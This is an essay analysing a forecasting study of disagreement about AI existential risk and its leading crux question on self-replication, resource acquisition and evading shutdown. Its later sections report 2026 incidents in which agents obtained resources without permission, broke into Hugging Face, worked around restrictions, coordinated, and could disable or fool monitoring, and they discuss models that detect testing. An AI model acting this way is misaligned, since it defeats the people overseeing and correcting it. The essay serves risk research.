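Two people can also converge more if they agree on what each answer would imply. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first sees a 1% chance of such growth and the second sees a 44% chance. This question would remove 99.3% of their disagreement, since they disagree only about whether the growth will happen, which they will know by 2030.

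Blake and Yael are far from that case. Their forecasts of the evaluators' findings are only 16.5 points apart, which limits the expected narrowing. If Blake had put the chance of a yes at 1%, as the median skeptic did, the expected narrowing of the raw gap would be about 2.8 points instead of one. More importantly, their forecasts of catastrophe would be at least 19.2 points apart whatever the evaluators found. Even if everyone knew the answer would be no, the question could close only about 15% of the raw gap.

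### How much the figure depends on the method

The combined probability matters most. Nobody in the study necessarily believed it, and it gives both people equal credit for foresight about the milestone, whatever their records or knowledge of AI. For Blake and Yael, other choices would give these results:

| Probability of a yes | Disagreement on the study's scale | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Blake's) | falls 9.6% | falls 1.83 points |
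| 22.17% (geometric mean of odds) | falls 5.3% | falls 1.04 points |
| 23.25% (simple average) | falls 4.7% | falls 0.92 points |
| 31.5% (Yael's) | rises 0.2% | hardly changes |

The published 5% convergence is best read as the expectation of an outsider who can't tell whether Blake or Yael is the better judge. Someone who trusts Blake about the next few years should expect nearly twice that much, and someone who trusts Yael should expect none.

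The same issue affects VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated VOI by weighting the sizes of one group's changes of mind by the other group's probabilities. This makes the median skeptic's VOI from the evaluation question about 120 times higher, because the concerned participants thought a yes much more likely. The researchers suggest that where there are differences like this, the two sides could bet on how much one of them will be surprised.

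Because Blake barely moves, the raw gap and the study's logarithmic scale give nearly the same result for Blake and Yael, but they can differ more for other pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If a skeptic moves from 0.1% to 0.2% while a worried person stays at 25%, the raw gap shrinks by 0.4%, but the disagreement on the study's scale falls by 12%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If Yael were paired with a skeptic who would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, as the median skeptic would, the raw gap would widen from 22.8 to 29.5 points, while the disagreement on the study's scale would fall by about 14%. Neither measure is right for every purpose, for the reasons Karger gave about ratios and percentage points.

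A more practical weakness is that all of the expected narrowing comes from Yael's forecast of 19.4% after a no, which the researchers calculated from Yael's other three numbers. If Yael had said 20.7% instead, the 5% narrowing would disappear, and at 18% it would roughly double, to 11%. Either reply would put the average of Yael's later forecasts within about one point of 22.9%, a small inconsistency for someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented event.

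Asking for that number directly would create another problem. The four numbers might be inconsistent, and the VOI formula in *The promise of conditional forecasting* would count the inconsistency toward the question's score. If someone's forecast rose from 10% to 13% just from thinking about a question, and would stay at 13% whatever the answer, learning the answer would be worthless to them, but the formula would still give the question 1.4% of the maximum score.

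Calculating VOD for each pair of forecasters and taking the median avoids combining one person's starting forecast with another's conclusions. Comparing the two groups' median forecasts can do this, because a group's medians before and after the answer may come from different people. In a ten-minute version of the evaluation question, the concerned group's median forecast started at 25% and was 20% after a yes and 12% after a no. The skeptics' median started at 0.1% and was 0.25% after a yes and 0.15% after a no. If each group's medians came from one person, those two people would move closer together whatever the answer, which two coherent forecasters who agreed on the chance of a yes could not expect.

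The median pair can still be unrepresentative. Blake would raise a forecast by only a tenth after a yes, while the median skeptic would raise it tenfold. For some other pairs, the same question would leave the gap unchanged or widen it. The 121 pairs also provide much less evidence than 121 independent observations would, because each participant belongs to as many as eleven of them. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of the question had similar median POMs, 5.69% and 5.35%, but the median VOD was nearly four times as high for the longer version. Questions can therefore rank differently by the amount of disagreement they remove than by the share they remove.

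Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much chance had affected the VOI rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions kept their places in nearly all samples. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and the participants' conditional forecasts, so readers can recalculate the results using another scale or another way of combining probabilities.

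## The 2023 experiment: which near-term questions mattered to each side

Blake, Yael and twenty others took part in an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. FRI ran the project from April 1 to May 31, 2023, as a sequel to the tournament, and published the full results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a 17-page account published in *Risk Analysis*.

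### Choosing the people and the questions

The researchers wanted two groups whose forecasts of the risk were far apart. They picked the eleven skeptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, favoring people who had explained their forecasts well and were easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. They expected everyone in the concerned group to put the risk above 10%, but the lowest initial forecast was 4%. Several people in this group also had strong public records on short-range forecasting questions.

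The label "skeptic" is relative. Many of the skeptics described themselves as worried about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the skeptics did extra preparation. They read essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The skeptics therefore had more help learning the other side's case than the concerned participants did.

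Most of the debate took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times on the forum when the discussion became combative.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers picked about eleven promising ones and quickly turned them into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. They suggested that participants spend ten minutes on each. They then wrote four questions more carefully on the most promising topics, and these took about an hour each. Three had a 2030 deadline, and the fourth was about explosive economic growth by 2070. The researchers measured VOI and VOD only for these 37 questions. They had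 rejected the other 200 or so ideas on their own judgment, so nobody knows how those would have scored.

### How the forecasts changed

| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

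The skeptics moved in both directions, so their median forecast could rise while their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. By the end, the forecasts of the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant were less than half a percentage point apart.

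Persuasion seems to explain little of this. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because governments and the public were starting to respond to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had just released. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no explanation.

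The concerned participants' changes over those two months were modest, but they reduced the disagreement more than the answer to the study's best question is expected to by 2030. On the study's scale, moving from the starting medians to the final ones removed about 27% of the disagreement, while the best question is expected to remove about 5%. The 5% averages over one answer that would bring the median pair together and another that would push them apart, so a single actual change can easily exceed it.

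Disagreement about whether a few people would survive also doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with the 250-fold difference between 25% and 0.1%.

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when scholars were asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and had new results to discuss, while the FRI participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

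### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the tournament, some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. If so, more contact with people who could explain it should have brought the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues think the 2023 study provides moderate evidence against that suspicion.

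The main evidence that each side understood the other is a survey at the end of the project, in which participants listed the best arguments for both views. The skeptics said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The concerned participants attributed all of these points to the skeptics. The skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group saw alignment as a hard technical problem, progress as unexpectedly fast, and AI companies as having reasons to be careless.

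A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study noticed that the skeptics' summaries of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission could be important, because someone who thinks survival needs a long chain of successes will start with a higher probability of catastrophe than someone who thinks catastrophe needs a long chain of failures. But Yael was the only participant quoted as making the argument in those terms, so it may not have been central for the rest of the group.

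The concerned group's summaries were also incomplete, leaving out the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. Two concerned participants did mention how long it takes to put AI to use in the economy.

The researchers judged how well the summaries matched, and they didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. They did ask what participants thought of the other group in general. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides complained that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

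In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he would reject the idea that misunderstanding explained the disagreement, though he added that readers might disagree after looking at the exchanges. He saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100. The study makes it unlikely that the groups disagreed simply because they didn't know the arguments. It provides less evidence about whether people who can repeat an argument also understand why their opponents find it convincing.

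### The questions that ranked highest

The table gives the median scores for some of the highest-ranked questions and for the six that had no value to the median member of either group. The columns for skeptics and concerned participants show VOI as a percentage of the maximum (POM). The column for pairs shows VOD as a POM, and a negative number means that the question is expected to widen the disagreement.

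| By 2030, will… | Notable for | Chance of a yes (skeptics / concerned) | Skeptics | Concerned | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more? | skeptics | 5% / 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | skeptics | 20% / 40% | 0.45% | 0 | 0 |
| AI have changed or heavily influenced an election, intentionally and on its own? | skeptics | 0.3% / 2% | 0.03% | 0.09% | −0.04% |
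| developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power? | skeptics | 5% / 30% | 0.04% | 0.38% | 2.01% |
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | concerned | 3% / 20% | 0 | 2.43% | −10.33% |
| two major powers spend at least a year in a declared war? | concerned | 2% / 11.5% | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | concerned, convergence | 1% / 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
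| experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | concerned | 5% / 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
| the computing power needed for top results in a major field of AI fall 100-fold in a month? | convergence | 2% / 15% | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1.43% |
| a robot assemble a complex model car from written instructions? | convergence | 5% / 20% | 0 | 0.46% | 2.81% |
| US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | no value | 10% / 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.09% |
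| the US require testing of AI systems before deployment? | no value | 10% / 80% | 0 | 0 | −0.03% |
| AI alone write five published academic reviews and five top-ten apps? | no value | 5% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| four peer-reviewed papers show AI systems adopting instrumental goals? | no value | 14% / 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of a panel from other sciences agree that intelligent agents tend to adopt such goals? | no value | 30% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
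| supporters of one US party be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority? | no value | 20% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most informative question for each group was whether people who currently share its view would change their minds. The skeptics' next-best question also depended on what superforecasters would think. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this is mostly because changes of opinion reflect new information. If people whose reasoning you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something surprising. A question about their opinions therefore covers many possible events at once, which raises its score but makes it less useful for deciding which events to watch.

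Apart from this, the two groups' top five questions had nothing in common. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether researchers were learning to align AI, while the skeptics wanted to know whether lethal technology was advancing and whether AI had actually sought power. The concerned group was also interested in war because, Karger explains, a war between major powers could lead to a rushed military effort to build better AI. The median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 40% if such a war broke out.

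Questions about what AI can do generally mattered little to the long-run forecasts. Both groups thought AI would probably reach a coding milestone by 2030, with median forecasts of 70% for skeptics and 65% for the concerned. But the answer had no informational value for the median skeptic and less than 0.5% of the maximum for the median concerned participant.

Of all the events, the evaluators' findings were by far the best at bringing the groups together. Both versions of the question about them had a median POM above 5%, while every other question was below 3%. One version or the other was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The best cruxes for the other 72 pairs were spread across 21 questions, none of which was best for more than seven pairs.

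The order of the questions depends partly on the measure. For the skeptics, the evaluation question ranks second by median POM but only eighth by median VOI, because raw VOI gives more weight to people with higher starting forecasts. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) discusses another measure, the likelihood ratio. Rosenberg and colleagues decided against it because it ignores how probable an event is. It would have favored red flags such as an AI that sways an election. That event would raise the median skeptic's forecast about tenfold, but the same skeptic gives it only a 0.3% chance of happening.

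### Questions that were worth nothing

A score of zero means that at least half of the group would keep exactly the same forecast whatever the answer was. Of the 37 questions, 17 scored zero for the skeptics and seven for the concerned participants, including the six that scored zero for both groups.

The most striking of the six questions is whether the US will make testing mandatory by 2030. The median concerned participant put the chance at 80% and the median skeptic put it at 10%, one of the largest differences in the study. By 2030, one group will look much better at forecasting AI policy than the other. But the median member of each group said the answer wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe, so it can't be expected to bring the groups closer together.

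Participants wrote only brief notes on the ten-minute questions, but these explain some of the zeros. More than half of each group saw 4% economic growth as irrelevant to AI risk. Many saw no clear connection between growth and the danger, and many thought 4% would be unremarkable. One participant noted that the US economy had grown faster than that every year from 1997 to 2000.

In other cases, the wording may have been the problem. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But the question about it required only four peer-reviewed examples. One concerned participant thought these would be easy to produce, a skeptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to have one, and another concerned participant said that everything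 depended on who was judging. Questions about more serious versions of the same behavior scored higher, including the one about developers disabling an AI that had sought power. A zero therefore shows that a particular question didn't matter to most participants, though the underlying topic may still matter to them a great deal.

### What each person could learn from their own best question

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at each participant's best question. The median score was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. They say at least half of each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle who could say for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

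A question of this quality might have a 20% chance of raising a skeptic's forecast from 1% to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%. These changes would be noticeable, but on average more than 90% of the skeptic's uncertainty would remain.

These scores are higher than the 1.15% and 2.43% for each group's top question because different people had different best questions. They are probably also somewhat too high, because taking each person's best score from dozens of quick forecasts tends to select ones that are high by chance. The growth question with the 2070 deadline can't have been among the questions used, since its median score in the concerned group was 8.93%, higher than the 5.29% median for that group's best questions.

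The 5–10% figure is easy to confuse with the 5% fall in disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues don't clearly separate the two when they write that a single near-term crux could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. That range comes from their VOI calculations, which concern how much one person learns.

For example, a concerned participant might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%. They see a 20% chance that the answer to a near-term question will lower their forecast to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. To them, the question is worth about 5% as much as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. If a skeptic agrees about the 20% chance but would stay at 0.1% either way, the same question should increase the pair's disagreement by about 2.5% on the study's scale.

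### How far the results go

The researchers chose the 22 participants for their extreme views and willingness to cooperate rather than at random, and found many of the concerned ones through the study's funder. Skeptics who thought the subject was silly would probably not have spent 80 hours on it. The resampling test showed that much of the skeptics' lower ranking was due to chance, but it only resampled these same people, so it can't show what a different group of skeptics, or a group with more moderate views, would have said.

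The difference in effort is another reason to treat the main result with caution. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the skeptics tended to spend longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines. But in the median pair, nearly all of the expected narrowing came from the concerned participant's forecasts, so the result relies heavily on the group that tended to spend less time.

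The researchers also didn't ask for forecasts that supposed several events had happened together, so the study doesn't measure their combined effect. Adding up the scores of the best questions would be wrong because the events are related. For example, AI is more likely to write and deploy other AI without permission in a world where evaluators find that AI can avoid shutdown, so someone who had already learned of the second event might change their forecast little on learning of the first. They could also change it a lot, if they would dismiss either event alone but not both.

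No single question that the researchers tested explains much of the disagreement between these two groups, and several topics people often argue about, such as near-term growth and mandatory testing, explain almost none of it. Near-term indicators that weren't tested might explain more. The researchers had hoped to find stronger cruxes, and they invited readers to propose some, with an online calculator for scoring them.

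The Forecasting Research Institute offered a reason to expect limited success. If people disagree a lot, it argued, probably no single question would reduce the disagreement much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This isn't true in general. One question about explosive growth by 2030 would remove almost all of the large disagreement between the imaginary pair at 1% and 40%. The argument works better for people who expect roughly the same near future, or who disagree about what the near future would mean, and the participants in these studies often fit one of these descriptions.

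Finding good questions is also hard. Dai and colleagues tested eight AI models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question that should be settled within a 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when the smaller question was answered. The three best models, all from early 2026, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random times, and the other five did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. The Polymarket questions were about events a few months away at most, and price changes showed whether people had changed their minds, but a search for cruxes about 2100 has no such feedback. The models' scores correlated strongly with their general ability (0.90), so newer models may be able to find better questions than people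 did in 2023.

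## The strongest question found: will evaluators report dangerous capabilities before 2030?

The forecasting question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether an evaluator would report by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models have three abilities. The evaluator could be METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, or another project with similar aims. Rosenberg and colleagues sometimes shorten the deadline to "before 2030", but a report published at any time during 2030 would count.

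These are the three abilities:

1. Devising effective strategies for autonomous replication, meaning detailed plans that a system could carry out to copy itself without direct human help.
2. Acquiring resources effectively, meaning that a system can independently get whatever it needs to run and to copy itself.
3. Evading deactivation "in the wild", meaning that a system can successfully resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment.

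The evidence can come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them. The evaluator's own standards determine what counts as effective.

### Why it ranked first

All 22 participants answered this question. The concerned participants' median forecast was a 25% chance of a yes, and their forecasts ranged from 3% to 60%. The skeptics' median was 1%. Eight of the eleven skeptics said 4% or less, though the highest said 25%.

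If the answer is yes, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. An appendix to the study instead gives 0.25%, which is also the median from the ten-minute version, so the size of this rise is uncertain. If the answer is no, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 22.8%.

This question was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs, partly because, unlike most others, it drew large disagreement and its answer mattered to the concerned group. It also suited the skeptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments about AI but said a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

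Most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing. Both groups thought a no more likely than a yes, and a no would reassure many of the concerned participants, because AI would have advanced for more than seven years without these abilities becoming apparent. Most skeptics thought a yes very unlikely, and the tenfold rise in their forecast after a yes would be only 0.9 percentage points. A yes would push many pairs further apart, since five of the concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points.

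### Flint and Riley

The answer should reduce disagreement much more for some pairs than for others. Flint, a skeptic, put the chance of a yes at 1%, and Riley, a concerned participant, put it at 55%. On the study's scale, the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement, more than four times the figure for the median pair, Blake and Yael.

Riley would not necessarily react much more strongly than Yael. Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. If Flint's forecast of catastrophe is close to zero and hardly moves, the 23% requires a difference of only about a dozen points between Riley's forecast after a yes and after a no. Yael's difference was 11. Flint and Riley stand out because they disagree so strongly about what the evaluators will find. Combining their odds the way the study does gives a yes a 10% chance, which is 45 points below Riley's own forecast of a yes. The combined forecast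 for Blake and Yael was only about 9 points below Yael's.

As with Blake and Yael, anyone who shares the worried person's forecast of a yes shouldn't expect the gap in percentage points to narrow.

Other pairs would probably move apart. Ume, another concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the chance of a yes at 6%. Ume's forecast would fall to 3% after a yes, so by the averaging rule it must rise to almost 64% after a no. A second concerned participant, who gave a yes a 40% chance, would go from 25% to 17% after a yes, and so to about 30% after a no. If evaluators find nothing by the end of 2030, both should be further from the typical skeptic than they were in 2023.

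### Why a yes might reassure people

Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants would become more worried if evaluators reported dangerous capabilities before 2030. The individual forecasts and explanations are more mixed, especially in the concerned group.

Ume argued that a powerful system that shared human goals might demonstrate such abilities when asked. A powerful system that didn't would reveal them only if it were capable enough to pass the tests but foolish enough to expose itself before it could take over. Ume thought the first case more likely, so most of the 6% probability of a yes was for worlds in which researchers had already solved the alignment problem. The forecast was so low partly because Ume doubted that evaluators would risk realistic tests of systems this capable.

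Zoe, another member of the concerned group, would be slightly reassured by a yes, because it would mean somebody was testing AI well enough to discover the problem by 2030. Others expected a yes to prompt governments to act. Riley thought it would make an adequate response more likely but would also mean dangerous AI was closer, and wasn't sure how the two effects would balance. Yael leaned toward seeing a yes as bad news, but admitted being confused and having given a conflicting answer elsewhere.

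A skeptic called James gave five reasons for not treating a yes as a path to disaster:

- The system might have the three abilities only in a very weak form.
- Evaluators would have shown that a system could do these things in the wild, but no such system need be loose there.
- Nothing in the criteria requires the system to harm anyone, even by accident.
- People would probably respond by working harder on alignment and safeguards.
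- The system needn't be able to improve itself.

James's fourth reason is much the same as the one that reassured some of the concerned participants. Several other skeptics also raised James's first reason, which concerns the quality of the evidence. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, partly because evaluators might push a model into certain behavior and then count it as a sign of danger. Blake's forecast for a model doing these things unprompted in the wild would have been "far, far lower." This helps explain why Blake would hardly react to a yes, since it could rest on behavior the evaluators had induced.

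Two skeptics would have raised their forecasts sharply after a yes. Gus would have gone from 0.5% to 5%, because a convincing yes would suggest that people were building autonomous systems that were hard to control. Kim would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, a 250-fold rise, because over the following 70 years one mistake or malicious person might release a self-copying system that nobody could track down. But Kim gave a yes only a 0.1% chance and said the size of the change would depend on whether the result was real or came from a researcher's toy model.

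### Where the question stands in December 2026

METR's 2026 conclusions support some parts of a yes answer and contradict another. In February and March, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether a "rogue deployment" was possible. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment inside the companies, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

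METR's terms don't match the 2023 wording exactly, so matching them to the three abilities takes some judgment.

Of these abilities, METR most clearly denied that agents could evade deactivation. Its conclusion concerned agents inside the companies that built them, where engineers have far more control than they would over a system running elsewhere. But METR also found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating opponents than at engineering, and these weaknesses would probably matter outside a company too.

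The evidence on acquiring resources is closer to a yes. METR's list of incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions includes some where they got or used resources they weren't supposed to have. A larger incident followed in July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reviewed the incident and found that the agents had worked around restrictions and coordinated with each other, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026). The incident shows that agents can obtain resources without permission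 in real systems, but not that they could keep themselves supplied for long once people were trying to stop them.

Whether AI can replicate autonomously remains an open question. Starting a minimal rogue deployment is related, but agents might do that on their developer's own computers without copying the underlying model anywhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests replication more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how often models released from 2023 to 2026 succeed at a simplified form of self-replication, which it describes as AI copying itself across computing systems. A high score would support a yes on the first ability, but because the tasks are simplified, it wouldn't alone satisfy the requirement for conditions close to the real world.

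The AI companies' own reports mostly address different questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rates three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in the ability to improve AI. None of these ratings is a judgment about replication or shutdown. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible." But this was a judgment about overall risk, and a model with dangerous abilities can still be low-risk because it doesn't try to cause harm or because its safeguards work.

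METR's denial is already somewhat dated. In June, METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible over the following months. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers a second risk assessment exercise, which METR carried out from August to October, and a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The conclusion from early 2026 is therefore good evidence about the models of that period but weaker evidence about their successors.

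With four years left, the median skeptic's 1% forecast now looks too low. Evading a determined shutdown may be much harder than the other two abilities, as two concerned participants argued in 2023, but the evidence on acquiring resources is stronger than a 1% forecast suggests.

A higher chance of a yes also weakens the case for expecting convergence. Blake and Yael's forecasts are no longer expected to converge once the probability of a yes reaches about a third. If their conditional forecasts are still the same, an observer who now puts the probability above a third should expect the answer to move the two further apart.

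### What would count as a yes

In the July incident, agents taking a test broke into real systems, which shows how hard it can be to separate a test from the wild. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test problems. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for such incidents because it treats software as a person and obscures other issues. The agents' motives don't matter for the 2023 question, which is only about what systems can do, but they do matter for the long-run forecast. METR reported in June that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. A skeptic could therefore accept that a system has all three abilities and still see little reason to expect a catastrophe.

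Test results can also be hard to interpret when models cheat. METR measures a model's ability partly by its time horizon, which is based on how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that one approach gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that none of its figures was a robust measurement of the model's abilities. If evaluators can't measure ordinary software skill more precisely than that, they may struggle to agree on whether a borderline case counts as replication.

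The criteria also leave partial passes unclear. They require "models" to have the three abilities, but don't make clear whether one system must have all of them. The first ability requires only good plans, while the other two seem to require success in practice. The third doesn't specify who is trying to shut the system down or how hard. A system might survive a careless attempt by one company but not a coordinated effort by several companies and a government. METR's conclusions from early 2026 depend on this distinction, because they are very different for starting a small deployment and for defending a large one.

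The rules leave many of these decisions to the evaluators. If several evaluators disagree, a panel of experts will try to determine what most of them believe. Another panel, of researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group, decides which organizations count as having METR's aims. It could presumably accept the AI Security Institute, but it is less clear whether it would accept an AI company's own safety team. That could matter because companies and outside evaluators sometimes disagree. For example, METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic and said it didn't adequately support the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

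Participants also worried about evaluators' incentives. Eve, a skeptic, thought safety organizations had strong reasons to announce that a system had technically met the criteria, since a dramatic finding would support their case. But evaluators also depend on the companies they study. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but some companies give it free access to their models. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. These pressures oppose each other, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

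METR may never issue a verdict in the form the question requires. It now recommends studying a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary written by a language model, says that METR has given low priority to a specific threshold for rogue replication and is concentrating on more general autonomous abilities. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president likewise focused on what AI systems had been observed doing. So the answer could be no simply because evaluators had found better ways to describe the danger.

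### What it would mean if evaluators find nothing

The expected convergence comes mainly from the question resolving "no", so it matters what that would be evidence of. It could mean that years of thorough testing found no dangerous capabilities. It could also mean that few people ran the right tests, or that those who did couldn't publish the results. The 2023 question doesn't distinguish between these cases.

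A simple calculation shows how much the quality of testing matters. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The forecaster thinks that the three abilities have a 50% chance of existing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that evaluators never report abilities that don't exist. The forecast after each answer then depends on how likely evaluators are to find and report the abilities if they do exist:

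| Chance that evaluators report the abilities if they exist | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% | 22% |
| 20% | 45% | 24% |
| 20% if a catastrophe is coming, 60% if it isn't | 22% | 25.4% |

In the first three rows, weaker testing makes a "no" answer less reassuring but doesn't change the meaning of a "yes". In the last row, both answers change direction because evaluators are more likely to find the dangerous abilities in worlds that avoid catastrophe, perhaps because good testing helps keep those worlds safe. A "yes" is mildly reassuring, as it was for Zoe, and a "no" is slightly worrying.

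The last row could also describe a world in which the most dangerous systems are the best at hiding what they can do. METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses evaluation awareness, in which an AI system detects that someone is testing it. If a system behaves differently during tests, a "no" answer could be much less informative. Some evidence counts against this worry for the models of early 2026. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, and that companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behavior. But the monitoring varied in quality, and METR also found that it could be disabled or fooled.

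Evaluators themselves sometimes rely on an absence of incidents. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about one model as people were using it, but much weaker evidence about later models or the more capable ones that companies use internally. The July incident involved OpenAI's internal agents. Hindustan Times reports that Hugging Face's systems were compromised from July 11 to 13 and that OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, so an outside observer would have seen nothing unusual in the days between.

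*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, 2026). METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and OpenAI disclosed six more in September when it announced a new system for reporting them. Better reporting would make the absence of a finding more informative, but it would also make incidents seem more common even if agents' behavior hadn't changed.

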